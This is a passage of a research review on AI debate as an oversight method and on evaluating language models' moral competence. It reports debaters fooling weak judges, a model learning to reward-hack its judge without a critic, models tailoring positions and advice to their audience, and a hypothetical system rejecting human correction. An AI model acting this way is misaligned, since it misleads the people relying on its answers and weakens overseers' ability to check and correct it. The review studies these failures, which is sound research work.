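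It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to ethics. In earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When they had no such text, debate didn't consistently beat letting judges answer alone. Debaters on an ethical question may know more facts and arguments than the judge, but they have no hidden text that contains the answer. Alice and Bob could tell the judge everything they know about the digital servant and still leave the main question open.

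### Debates on moral questions

Two studies from 2025 had models debate questions with no answer key. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) collected 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which four models' opinions stayed the same when the questions were reworded. The models then debated each other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, as judge. Because the researchers couldn't check whether the verdicts were correct, they measured which debaters won.

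In some of the debates, models could choose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge whose opinions conflicted with their own. For example, a model that put duty before revenge would read that the judge was vindictive. The models tended to choose the side the judge would prefer. This should worry a developer who wants honest moral advice, because the models were adapting their position to the audience before the debate had started.

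Models won more often when they argued for their own opinions. The 2025 study presents this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may have shared many of the debaters' opinions. And a model that sincerely holds a false moral view could be just as persuasive as one that holds a true view. When another model compared the arguments directly, it preferred the ones that debaters had made against their own opinions. In debates where the models took turns, the judge also favoured whoever spoke second.

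In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had models debate 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing the posts that had divided commenters most. The models gave their own verdicts, with no separate judge, and could revise them after reading each other's explanations, over up to four rounds.

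When GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in six of the 1,000 dilemmas and Gemini changed its verdict in 412, so when they resolved an initial disagreement, they nearly always settled on GPT-4.1's verdict. But when the models answered one after another, GPT-4.1 strongly tended to agree with whoever had spoken before it, even though it had instructions to find the correct verdict and not to change its mind just to reach agreement. Who behaved badly in a dilemma doesn't depend on which model speaks first, so agreement between these models is weak evidence that they were right.

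### Persuasion that outruns truth

A debater can also win by using tricks that the opponent fails to expose or the judge fails to notice. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. When one side used rhetoric designed to exploit common biases, verdicts moved towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only rhetoric that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric probably has a smaller effect, but training debaters to win would also select for rhetoric that works.

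In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied debate training by having one copy of a Google model solve mathematics problems and another copy argue that the solutions were wrong. A weaker model judged whether each solution was correct, and its verdicts determined the reward. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

Without the critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. The critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the real answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. This is good evidence that debate can reduce reward hacking, at least in mathematics.

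In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, which had no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. The method worked only after they imposed limits of up to 150 words, which also stopped the critic from explaining complicated points. In ethics, developers might notice that critiques were getting longer, but without an answer key they couldn't easily tell whether the extra length was helping the judge or misleading it.

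Debate could become less reliable as the debaters become more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best at a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, but every method failed more often as the overseen system became stronger. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), people are also more likely to defer inappropriately to a system they believe knows more than they do. A judge who considers the debaters moral experts might accept a conclusion without following the argument.

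### Arguments too long to check

An honest debater may know that a conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake in the argument for it. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. They found it when people debated physics questions with known answers. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with only a few false steps, and neither side knew which steps were false.

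Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it has smaller prime factors, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no such factors below some value *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which would be able to find the factors. A judge might easily recognise this example as a trick, but Barnes and Christiano could not find a reliable way to tell the dishonest physics arguments from honest ones, which were also long and complicated.

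If an argument has 200 steps and one of them is false, a judge who can check only ten at random has a 5% chance of finding the false one. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

Philosophers face a similar problem with arguments that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a small, very happy one. Many are sure that some step is wrong but disagree about which. Others accept the conclusion, so a judge can't assume that the argument contains a mistake.

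Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules of debate to deal with arguments whose flaws are too well hidden to find. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins, so a dishonest prover gains nothing from hiding a flaw.

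Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. The cost is that an honest prover may lose with a correct argument if small changes in the probabilities would overturn it. Suppose an argument needs 20 independent claims to be true, and all of them are. If the estimator gives each a probability of 97%, the prover may be unable to show that any one of these figures is too low. But the probability that all 20 are true is then only

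0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%

The prover's argument fails even though every step was correct. An argument with several independent lines of support would still succeed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should distrust arguments that depend so precisely on many uncertain judgements, and this seems reasonable in ethics too.

So far the method exists only as theory, and an early version of the main theorem contained an error that three of the researchers later found and corrected. The theory also assumes that whenever a debate reaches a claim simple enough for a person to judge, the person's answer is correct. The proof therefore shows that debate can work out what follows from people's judgements. If people are wrong about whether contentment is enough for the digital servant, even a perfect debate will reproduce their error.

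### Judges and their moral views

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell describe debate as amplifying a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A biased judge who is willing to change when someone points out the bias could reach better answers through debate. But a judge who enjoys having the bias confirmed would reward debaters for confirming it, which could be worse than having no debate. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works only for judges above some level of ability, but they say this is an intuition and that nobody knows whether people are above that level.

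Irving and Askell want social scientists to help with debate research. Machine learning researchers know how to train debaters, but finding out how people reason, which biases they can overcome and how to train them requires experiments on people. In 2019, Irving and Askell proposed using human debaters in these experiments because AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language. Models now can, but researchers still need to study the human judges.

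Irving and Askell ask whether some people are much better judges of debates than others, just as some amateurs are much better than many professional forecasters at predicting world events. They also ask whether people who judge well in one field also judge well in others. If not, success on detective stories would be a poor way to choose judges for ethics. The debate format matters too. In one of their informal trials, two computer scientists debated a technical question before a layperson, who believed the dishonest debater because of a simple misunderstanding. The honest debater didn't correct it because he or she hadn't realised what the judge was thinking. Irving and Askell then let a judge ask questions during the debate.

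Irving and Askell hope to reach the answer a person would give if their biases were pointed out and they had all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. They connect this with reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting their general principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. They expect that people will still disagree about some moral questions even then. In those cases, they want an AI system to choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or to wait while people deliberate further. The company could follow this advice by not creating the digital servant yet.

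Human philosophers have been debating for much longer than any AI system, and many of their debates haven't converged. Bad habits that a strict format would prevent, such as changing the subject or defending a vague claim, may explain some of this. But in Newcomb's problem, both sides know exactly where they disagree and still choose differently. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion throughout a debate, and say that debate isn't working if each new statement still changes that opinion at the end. This would detect a judge who keeps changing their mind, but not two judges who have settled on opposite answers.

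### What a test on ethical questions could measure

Researchers can test debate on ethical questions without knowing all the correct answers, because they sometimes know what an answer shouldn't depend on. Irving and Askell give the example of an experiment that sent employers about 5,000 CVs with names that sounded either white or African American. The choice of name changed how often employers replied. Researchers can recognize this bias without knowing who deserved each job, and they could test whether a short debate reduces it.

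Researchers could also test how much the debaters' skill affects the verdict. Suppose several hundred people judge a plan to create a digital servant. Half see a stronger model argue against the plan and a weaker one argue for it, and the other half see the sides reversed. If 70% of the first group and only 35% of the second call the plan wrong, the verdict depends heavily on which side had the stronger model. If the figures are 52% and 50%, skill made little difference, though both groups could still share a bias.

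In the same experiment, researchers could record whether judges who started with opposite views moved closer together, and whether they still held their new views a month later. They could insert arguments whose flaws experts agree on, such as the weak reply about Aunt Dahlia, and see whether debate helps judges reject them. They could also compare the judges' verdicts with those of people who had studied the question for several weeks. If a half-hour debate usually led to the same view as weeks of study, debate would at least be a quick substitute for careful thought.

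It would be harder to test whether debate can correct a moral view that nearly everyone in a society holds. Researchers could train a model judge only on texts written before 1700, when many writers accepted slavery, and have modern models debate slavery in front of it. In some debates, the stronger model would need to defend slavery. If the judge turned against slavery even in those debates, that would be some evidence that debate can improve a judge's moral views, and not just move them towards those of the better debater.

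## Moral competence as a research target

A modern language model will almost certainly produce the answer that slavery is wrong. It might do so by reasoning about what slavery does to people, or by repeating the judgment in nearly all its training texts on the subject. To tell which, researchers would have to test the model on a wrong that its training texts don't condemn.

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in Nature in 2026, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and her colleagues distinguish "moral performance" from "moral competence". According to UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham publication, the first means producing morally appropriate answers, and the second means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

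Joshua May, a philosopher at the university who worked on the roadmap, says that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the New York Times's ethics columnist. But he thinks plausible advice is not enough to show moral expertise. The distinction would matter if, for example, a hospital wanted an AI system to allocate organs for transplant. Nobody could test the system on every combination of patients, so the hospital would need some reason to expect good decisions in untested cases. Haas and colleagues think moral competence is likely to be the best evidence of this.

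### Why good answers are weak evidence

Models have been trained on most existing moral test questions, along with commentary on the answers. A high score on a familiar dilemma may therefore reflect only memorization. Haas and colleagues want testers to write new cases that detect when a model is predicting what people want to hear.

One example from this research involves artificial insemination that makes a man the genetic half-brother of the child he raises as a father. This could happen if the man was infertile and his own father donated the sperm. A model that judged the case by resemblance might call it incest. A competent model would rule out two common reasons for condemning incest, because nobody has had sex with a relative and the child's genetic parents aren't related to each other. It would then check for other reasons that might apply, such as how the child would feel on finding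 out.

A tester could then change one detail at a time. If the sperm came from the woman's father instead, the genetic parents would be closely related, and the model's answer should express much more concern. If only the family's surname changed, the answer should stay the same.

Models often fail the second kind of check. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to reply briefly in their own words or choose from a list. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could affect models' answers.

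In the roadmap, Haas and colleagues propose building questions from parts that testers can swap, some morally relevant and others not. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. They don't think a clever test can deal with differences in moral norms between cultures, and suggest that this may require a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures.

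### Changing details that shouldn't matter

*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test of this sort. Several of the researchers, including Haas, had also worked on the roadmap. They used 200 dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, each with one consideration for an action and one against it. A scripted user asked a model for advice and discussed the dilemma with it over a few turns. The researchers ran 48,000 of these conversations across four models. One of the four, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also served as the judge, rating each piece of advice from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it").

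| What changed | Should it affect the advice? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The user added a remark about the weather | No | No effect |
| The user added a relevant fact | Yes | Average shifts of up to 0.66 in everyday dilemmas |
| The two considerations came in the opposite order | No | Advice reversed in 13–22% of cases |
| The considerations came in two messages instead of one | No | Advice reversed in 10–24% of cases |
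| The user stated an opinion | No | Three models moved towards it by 0.04 to 0.13 on average; Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift |

The relevant facts are an important control, because a model that never changed its advice would pass all the other checks. In one conversation, a model advised a traveller to expose a resort's unethical practices, and the traveller replied that they had no Wi-Fi and were leaving in two hours, which is a good reason to reconsider. Claude changed its advice less than the other models did, and in dilemmas about AI agents its advice hardly changed when the new fact favoured the action.

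The order of the considerations made a significant difference only when they came in separate messages, and models then gave more weight to the later one. Tennant and colleagues compare this to claiming that 3 + 1 = 4 but 1 + 3 = 5, which reveals a mistake even if the reasoning is hidden. They also found that models wrote more rationalisations after a user stated an opinion. They call this moral deliberative sycophancy because the model adjusts both its reasons and its verdict to suit the user.

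Some of the reversals may mean less than they appear to. The dilemmas were close calls, so a small shift could turn a weak yes into a weak no. The researchers also couldn't afford to run every conversation several times to see how often the advice changed by chance, and they didn't put people through the same conversations.

Irrelevant detail seems to affect models less than it used to. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2025) compared people's and models' analyses of 12 cases. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who worked on that study, says that the models did at least as well as people at first but did worse when the researchers added a lot of irrelevant information. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (Lazar, 2026), he describes a later test with 1,000 cases, in which such distractions hardly affected which morally relevant features the models identified. He accepts that the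 newer test may simply be too easy.

### Grading the reasoning

Consistency tests can expose bad reasoning without anyone having to grade it. In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) grade the reasoning itself, using a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios. In some, a person wants advice, for instance about whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked to show they care. In others, an AI agent must decide how to act, for instance whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Many scenarios come from two existing collections of dilemmas, and the team developed the rest from ethics literature, debating cases and case studies.

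The team recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of whom had doctorates, to write a rubric for each scenario. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria, at least 20 per scenario, weighted from −3 (very harmful to the answer) to +3 (essential). They cover whether a model identifies the relevant considerations, weighs them against one another, reasons clearly, gives helpful advice and avoids recommending anything harmful. A second expert reviewed each rubric, and a language model then used the rubrics to mark the models' work.

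Chiu and colleagues mainly marked the reasoning that models write before they answer. The 14 models satisfied an average of 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 48% of those about weighing considerations. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that relying on AI chess tutors might make students worse at thinking for themselves, and so worse in tournaments.

Scores on the benchmark had almost no correlation with scores in mathematics, programming or general reasoning, or with how much users liked a model (correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22). This seems to support Dai's worry that AI could become much better at science without improving at philosophy. The evidence is weak, though, because with 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.67. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company, and Chiu and colleagues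 suspect this is because the smaller models spell out more of their steps.

Another problem is that some companies release only a summary of a model's reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest score for weighing considerations, which may be due more to the summary than to the model. But it came first when *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) scored the final answers of 13 models.

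Zhu and Lazar argue that the benchmark understates models' ability at moral reasoning. The experts wrote rubrics listing what a good analysis should contain, while the models had to write the analysis itself. When Zhu and Lazar gave three leading models the experts' task, the models' rubrics covered 84–89% of what the experts' rubrics contained, while the same models' written analyses scored 68–72%.

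Zhu and Lazar also thought many of the experts' criteria were too specific. The experts had instructions to write criteria that most good answers would meet. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against this instruction and suggested changes. A second model reviewed the suggestions, and Zhu and Lazar then changed 44% of the criteria. The average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of this increase is fair, because a criterion that demands two things can hide that a model got one of them right. But more general criteria are easier to satisfy. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, almost as high as Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2. Before extra training, the same small model solved fewer than a third of Qi and colleagues' logic puzzles. It seems more likely that the new rubrics mostly reward mentioning the right topics than that moral analysis is much easier than those puzzles. Zhu and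 Lazar accept that such a rubric can't properly test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning before it.

### Reconstructing moral arguments

*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) looks more directly at how reasons support a conclusion. A language model extracted arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles, on consequentialism (which judges acts by their results), deontology (which is about duties and rights) and virtue ethics (which is about good character). Expert reviewers rejected about a third of the arguments. The tested models then had to work out either the conclusion from the premises or the premises from the conclusion.

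One argument has these premises:

1. False belief is bad in itself, whether or not it causes any pain.
2. Deceiving people and breaking promises cause false beliefs, or are attempts to cause them.
3. Acts that cause something bad in itself are wrong unless something else overrides this.

The conclusion is that deception and breaking promises are wrong even when they cause no pain or loss of pleasure.

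The score, called F1, combines precision *P*, the share of a model's answers that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of the correct answers that it found:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a model lists four possible conclusions and one is correct, its precision is 1/4 and its recall is 1, so it scores only 0.4. Models often listed several conclusions. They also tended to split the conclusion above into one claim about deception and another about promises. The AI judge matched neither to the combined claim, so a correct answer scored zero.

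In the first round, 12 models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. Kierans and colleagues then tried different instructions on five models. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find raised its score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. When each model used the format that suited it best, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68, but these scores are inflated because the researchers chose the formats after seeing the results. When every model received the same improved instructions, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58. Format therefore explains a good part of the low scores and most of the differences between models.

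When the models had to find a conclusion, removing the encyclopedia passage barely hurt their performance and often improved it. They probably already knew these arguments, which is the memory problem the roadmap describes. New arguments written by philosophers would make a better test. Having people take the test would also help, because nobody yet knows what a good score is.

### Judging the goal itself

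Jacob Sparks's essay *Machines and Moral Judgment*, which won a prize in the AI Impacts contest, argues that an AI system with fully general abilities will be good only if it can make its own moral judgements. A model could reconstruct every argument for utilitarianism without ever asking whether utilitarianism is right, and Sparks considers the ability to ask such questions essential.

He starts from what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the King Midas problem. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and so lost his food and his daughter. Similarly, a powerful AI system whose only goal is to cure cancer might give people tumours in order to run more experiments. Russell proposes giving the system no fixed goal except satisfying human preferences, which it would have to learn by watching what people do.

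Sparks replies that people can prefer terrible things. Whole societies have preferred to keep some people subservient because of their race or sex. Russell expects cruel preferences to lose some weight because they conflict with other people's preferences, but Sparks thinks they should count for nothing, even if everyone shares them. Whether something satisfies a preference is a different question from whether it is good. In chess, a good move is one that makes winning more likely. Nobody has a similar definition of a good action in general, so a system that can do anything needs to be able to think about what is good.

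In Sparks's view, installing a moral theory, even a correct one, wouldn't produce moral competence. Someone who treats "right" as another word for "produces the most happiness" can't wonder whether producing the most happiness would be right in a particular case. Moral judgement requires what he calls reflective distance, the ability to step back from any motive and ask whether to act on it.

It is hard to see how to build this with reinforcement learning, because the reward drives everything the system learns to do and the system has no way to evaluate whether the reward is worth pursuing. Training a model to predict people's moral verdicts would have the same problem, and might also tie the model to the moral views of one time and place. Russell's system would start out uncertain about what people want, but with enough observation it could become certain and stop inquiring. Sparks would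 like some uncertainty to be permanent, but he doesn't know what kind, and he calls his suggestions highly speculative.

His case against relying on preferences is convincing. It is less clear that the machine has to make moral judgments itself, because developers could restrict what AI systems may do and leave moral decisions to people. Lazar offers a reason to think this won't be enough. AI agents will face too many kinds of situation for anyone to write a rule for each, and having people review every decision would defeat the purpose of using agents. Even a separate system that blocks bad actions would have to be able to recognise them.

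However, a system that can question any goal might reject good ones. For example, it could decide that letting people correct its mistakes is wrong.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic has had to decide how far to trust its models' moral judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have.

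Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, partly because a model can learn something broader and worse from a narrow rule. For example, if Claude had to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't help the person, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

Anthropic doesn't give Claude a moral theory to apply. It uses "good values" to mean genuine care and practical wisdom, not a fixed list of correct positions. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the company says it is more interested in Claude's ethical practice than in its theorising. People can try to be good without first settling deep philosophical questions, and Anthropic hopes Claude can too. It wants Claude to behave in ways that people from many ethical traditions would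 recognise as sensible and open-minded, and it asks for professional reticence on contested political and social questions.

Anthropic makes an exception for human oversight. It asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct or stop it, even when Claude is confident that ethics requires otherwise, because training is unreliable. A model with bad values could be just as confident as one with good values, and the model and its developers might both be unable to tell the difference. Claude may question this rule but not act against it. Anthropic hopes Claude will agree with the reasoning, and says a good person in Claude's position would accept such oversight for now.

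Lazar and two colleagues asked models from different companies to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, in cases where helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused nearly as often as they did in control cases where refusing was justified. Grok tended to help in both kinds of case. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better, though not perfectly. Lazar thinks OpenAI's published specification for its models probably explains their obedience. Google seems to emphasise moral judgement less in training than Anthropic does, but Gemini still did well, so Anthropic's approach may not explain Claude's results.

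### Whose ethics?

An article in Lawfare objects that the values in Anthropic's document, such as privacy and individual autonomy, are those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Similar doubts apply to tests of moral competence. For example, 83% of the experts who wrote MoReBench's rubrics were from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, so a model's high score might just mean that its moral reasoning resembles theirs.

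Chiu and colleagues checked whether their rubrics favour particular verdicts. For 30 cases, some experts wrote careful arguments for one conclusion and others wrote careful arguments for the opposite one. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rubrics therefore don't seem to punish a model for reaching the wrong conclusion. (These scores are also well short of the maximum of 1, so a middling score doesn't necessarily mean bad reasoning.)

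But a rubric can still favour its author's view of what matters. Suppose a farmer asks whether to switch to cheaper cages for his hens, and the rubric covers his income, his workers and his customers but not the hens. A model could get full marks while ignoring the hens, and would get no credit for discussing their suffering.

Researchers can avoid taking sides by grading a model's reasoning within several moral theories. For another 150 examples, Chiu and colleagues had experts write rubrics that each follow a single theory, and told the models which theory to use. An expert can write such a rubric without believing the theory.

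| Theory | Rough idea | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | Act on principles that you could want everyone to follow | 65.9% |
| Act utilitarianism | Do whatever produces the most happiness | 64.8% |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | Act as a person of good character would | 58.0% |
| Gauthier's contractarianism | Follow rules that self-interested people would agree to | 56.7% |

The fifth theory was Scanlon's contractualism, under which an act is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. Individual models scored between 41% and 72% on it.

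This answers part of the objection, because a model can do well under a theory that the examiner rejects. But all five theories come from Western philosophy, and a model that applies all of them well still has to decide what to do when they conflict. It could even use that skill to pick whichever theory supports the user's opinion.

Lazar takes a different pluralist approach. He doesn't assume that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers, so he asks whether a model's answer is well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range. This leaves room for disagreement, but a society can accept terrible views. In many places in 1700, a well-reasoned defence of slavery would have met both criteria.

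Consistency tests require agreement about what is irrelevant, though no one has to choose the right verdict. Tennant and colleagues count the user's stated opinion as irrelevant. That seems right when the question is whether to expose a fraud. But when someone is deciding whether to give up a career to look after a parent, their values may properly affect the answer.

Lazar also wonders whether being reasonable is enough for AI systems much more powerful than today's. His standard would allow a system whose whole morality was a selfish principle of leaving others alone. People can live with a neighbour like that, but a superintelligence would have far more power over them. Training it to follow one demanding view of moral truth would be frightening for everyone who disagreed. Lazar would rather treat it as liberals treat the state, by limiting its power and requiring it to justify its actions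 in terms the people affected couldn't reasonably reject. This is a moral position too, close to Scanlon's, and a committed utilitarian might not accept it.

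## Extending human concepts to new cases

Even an AI system with strictly limited powers would have to apply ideas such as honesty and harm to situations that people have never faced. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith argues that this is a philosophical task. He works on Claude's values at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

Philosophers often take a concept that people use confidently in familiar cases and work out how it applies in strange ones. For example, a philosopher might define knowledge as justified true belief. But suppose you glance at a clock at three o'clock and it reads three, but it stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Your belief is true and you had a good reason for it, yet most people would hesitate to say that you knew the time.

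Dai also sees philosophy as a way to handle unfamiliar cases. Carlsmith gives three reasons why AI systems will need it. A system that behaves well in safe tests must also behave well the first time it has a real chance to do damage. People will want AI's help in adapting their ideas and customs to a world that AI has changed. And AI systems will apply concepts such as honesty to their own decisions, sometimes without being able to ask anyone. They will do this with far more information and power than any person has had.

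### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers typically extend a concept by seeking reflective equilibrium between their principles and their judgements about cases. The term comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, reflective equilibrium is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

Suppose Maya wants to know what honesty requires. She starts with the principle that honest people never say anything false, so a house seller who denies that the roof leaks is dishonest. But another seller paints over the damp patch and says nothing, and Maya is sure he is dishonest too. She changes the principle to one on which honest people never try to give anyone a false belief. This rules out bluffing at poker, which seems fine to her, so she adds an exception for people who have agreed to be misled.

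Under the new principle, it is also wrong for Maya to tell her grandmother that she loves an ugly jumper. Maya had always thought this was harmless. This time she keeps the principle and changes her mind about the case, because she realises that she would hate to be in her grandmother's position.

A narrow version of the method would let Maya make only small changes to her initial judgements. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, she would also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant findings from fields such as psychology, and any of her judgements could change. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider everything relevant.

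Maya's brother starts with the same judgements but feels more strongly about the jumper, so he keeps that judgement and adds an exception for small kindnesses. Each has a principle that fits their judgements, but they disagree. Maya might have ended up with her brother's principle if she had thought about the cases in a different order. Rawls accepted that the course of someone's reflection could affect where they end up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgements, and expertise didn't reduce the effect.

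### Why "human-like" and not "correct"

Maya or her brother may have made a mistake. Carlsmith leaves that possibility open, but he thinks some questions, especially in ethics, may have no objectively right answer. His example is whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. People with different values disagree about this, and people with the same values can also disagree if they extend them differently. Two people might both want to avoid unnecessary suffering but disagree about whether a modest medical advance makes a pig's suffering necessary.

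People have their own way of extending their values to new cases, even if they can't describe it, so they may still care a great deal about how an AI system answers questions about those cases. Carlsmith therefore wants AI systems to do the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, whether or not it is correct in some absolute sense. He suspects that some questions outside ethics are similar, such as whether to keep using an old concept after science has changed our picture of the world.

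This changes what developers have to do. In mathematics, they can hope that any sufficiently intelligent system would converge on the same methods, whereas Carlsmith compares teaching human-like philosophy to bringing someone up in a culture. Suppose AI systems from two unrelated alien civilisations both approved of the experiments on pigs. This is some evidence about the answer if the question has an objective one, but if the answer we want depends on a human way of reasoning, their agreement may only show that the two civilisations have similar habits.

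Reflective equilibrium is popular but hard to pass on because it hasn't been described precisely. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, note that there have been almost no attempts to formalise it. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends it for aligning language models, partly because it allows continual revision. But critics call the method nearly empty, since its defenders can treat almost any objection as one more thing to reflect on. Instructing a model to seek reflective equilibrium wouldn't settle whether it should follow Maya or her brother. One reader of Carlsmith's essay thought that building the method into the definition of human-like philosophy could itself be a philosophical mistake.

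A model could also inherit the faults of human practice. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that anyone trying to align AI must address the claim that natural selection shaped some human values in ways that make them untrustworthy. For example, many people think it is worse to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley than to divert the trolley so that it kills someone else. The philosopher Peter Singer suggests that we recoil from the push because our ancestors could kill people that way, whereas nobody could divert a trolley until recently.

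Human philosophers also criticise inherited reactions, and Carlsmith's definition refers to what people would endorse on reflection, not what they think now. But what people would endorse depends on how they reflect, and a developer would be trying to teach an AI how to reflect.

### Whose practice

Carlsmith compares the question of whose philosophy AI should learn to the familiar question of whose values it should have. He takes no position on either, except that the answer should be some human or group of humans. This leaves a lot open because, as one reader pointed out, humans also produced the Aztec worldview.

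In a reply to the essay, Dai argues that people disagree so much, even within one philosophical tradition, that much of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers could impose their own tradition on everyone else, have AI reproduce the whole range of human traditions, or find some compromise. Dai finds none of these options attractive or acceptable.

Disagreement means someone is wrong only if there is something to be right about. If Carlsmith's suspicion about ethics is correct, Maya and her brother can disagree without either being mistaken. But that would make the choice between traditions harder to justify, because a developer couldn't defend imposing one by saying it is true.

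Rawls's later work suggests a political compromise based on principles that people with different moral outlooks can each accept for their own reasons. A Kantian, a utilitarian and a religious believer might all object to an AI system that secretly exploits people's fears. Such agreement could give developers a widely acceptable starting point, but the three might still extend the principle differently in unclear cases.

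### Knowing how people would reason, and reasoning that way

Carlsmith separates the capability to do human-like philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to have the capability eventually, because a system better than people at everything would also be better at this. It could work out how people would apply the concept of honesty to a new case. But it could know what people would conclude and still act on something else, just as a historian can work out how a medieval theologian would have judged a loan with interest without sharing the theologian's view.

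Carlsmith thinks disposition is the main challenge, largely because it is hard to get a model to do its best at any work that people can't easily check. He considers two reasons why this might be harder in philosophy than in other such work. Training on other tasks might teach a model the best way to assess the safety of a new technology, if there is one best way, but it may do little to teach a specifically human way of extending moral concepts. Philosophy also provides less feedback than long-term forecasting, where developers can at least grade a model's short-term forecasts.

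In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith sees grounds for some optimism. He points out that models learn human concepts early, from human writing, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. He also thinks that models' good behaviour has carried over fairly well to new situations. A model's concept of honesty doesn't have to match ours exactly. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest whenever it matters, and so could a model with a somewhat stranger idea. The match has to be closer in cases that are both subtle and important.

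Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether four models act on the values they state. For each of 500 situations in which someone wanted advice, a model selected which of ten values, such as security or benevolence, the advice should encourage. It then wrote the advice, and other models labeled which values the advice encouraged. Agreement between the selected values and the labels was between 0.44 and 0.48, on a scale where perfect agreement is 1 and random labels get about 0.3.

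Three of the four models became less consistent when they wrote out their reasoning first. GPT-4o's consistency fell from 0.453 to 0.415, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 0.477 to 0.498. This fits Carlsmith's worry that a model can know a value and even discuss it without acting on it. But some of the mismatch may be harmless, since good advice doesn't have to address every value that matters. Three of the models were also old or small by the standards of late 2026.

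### Manipulation

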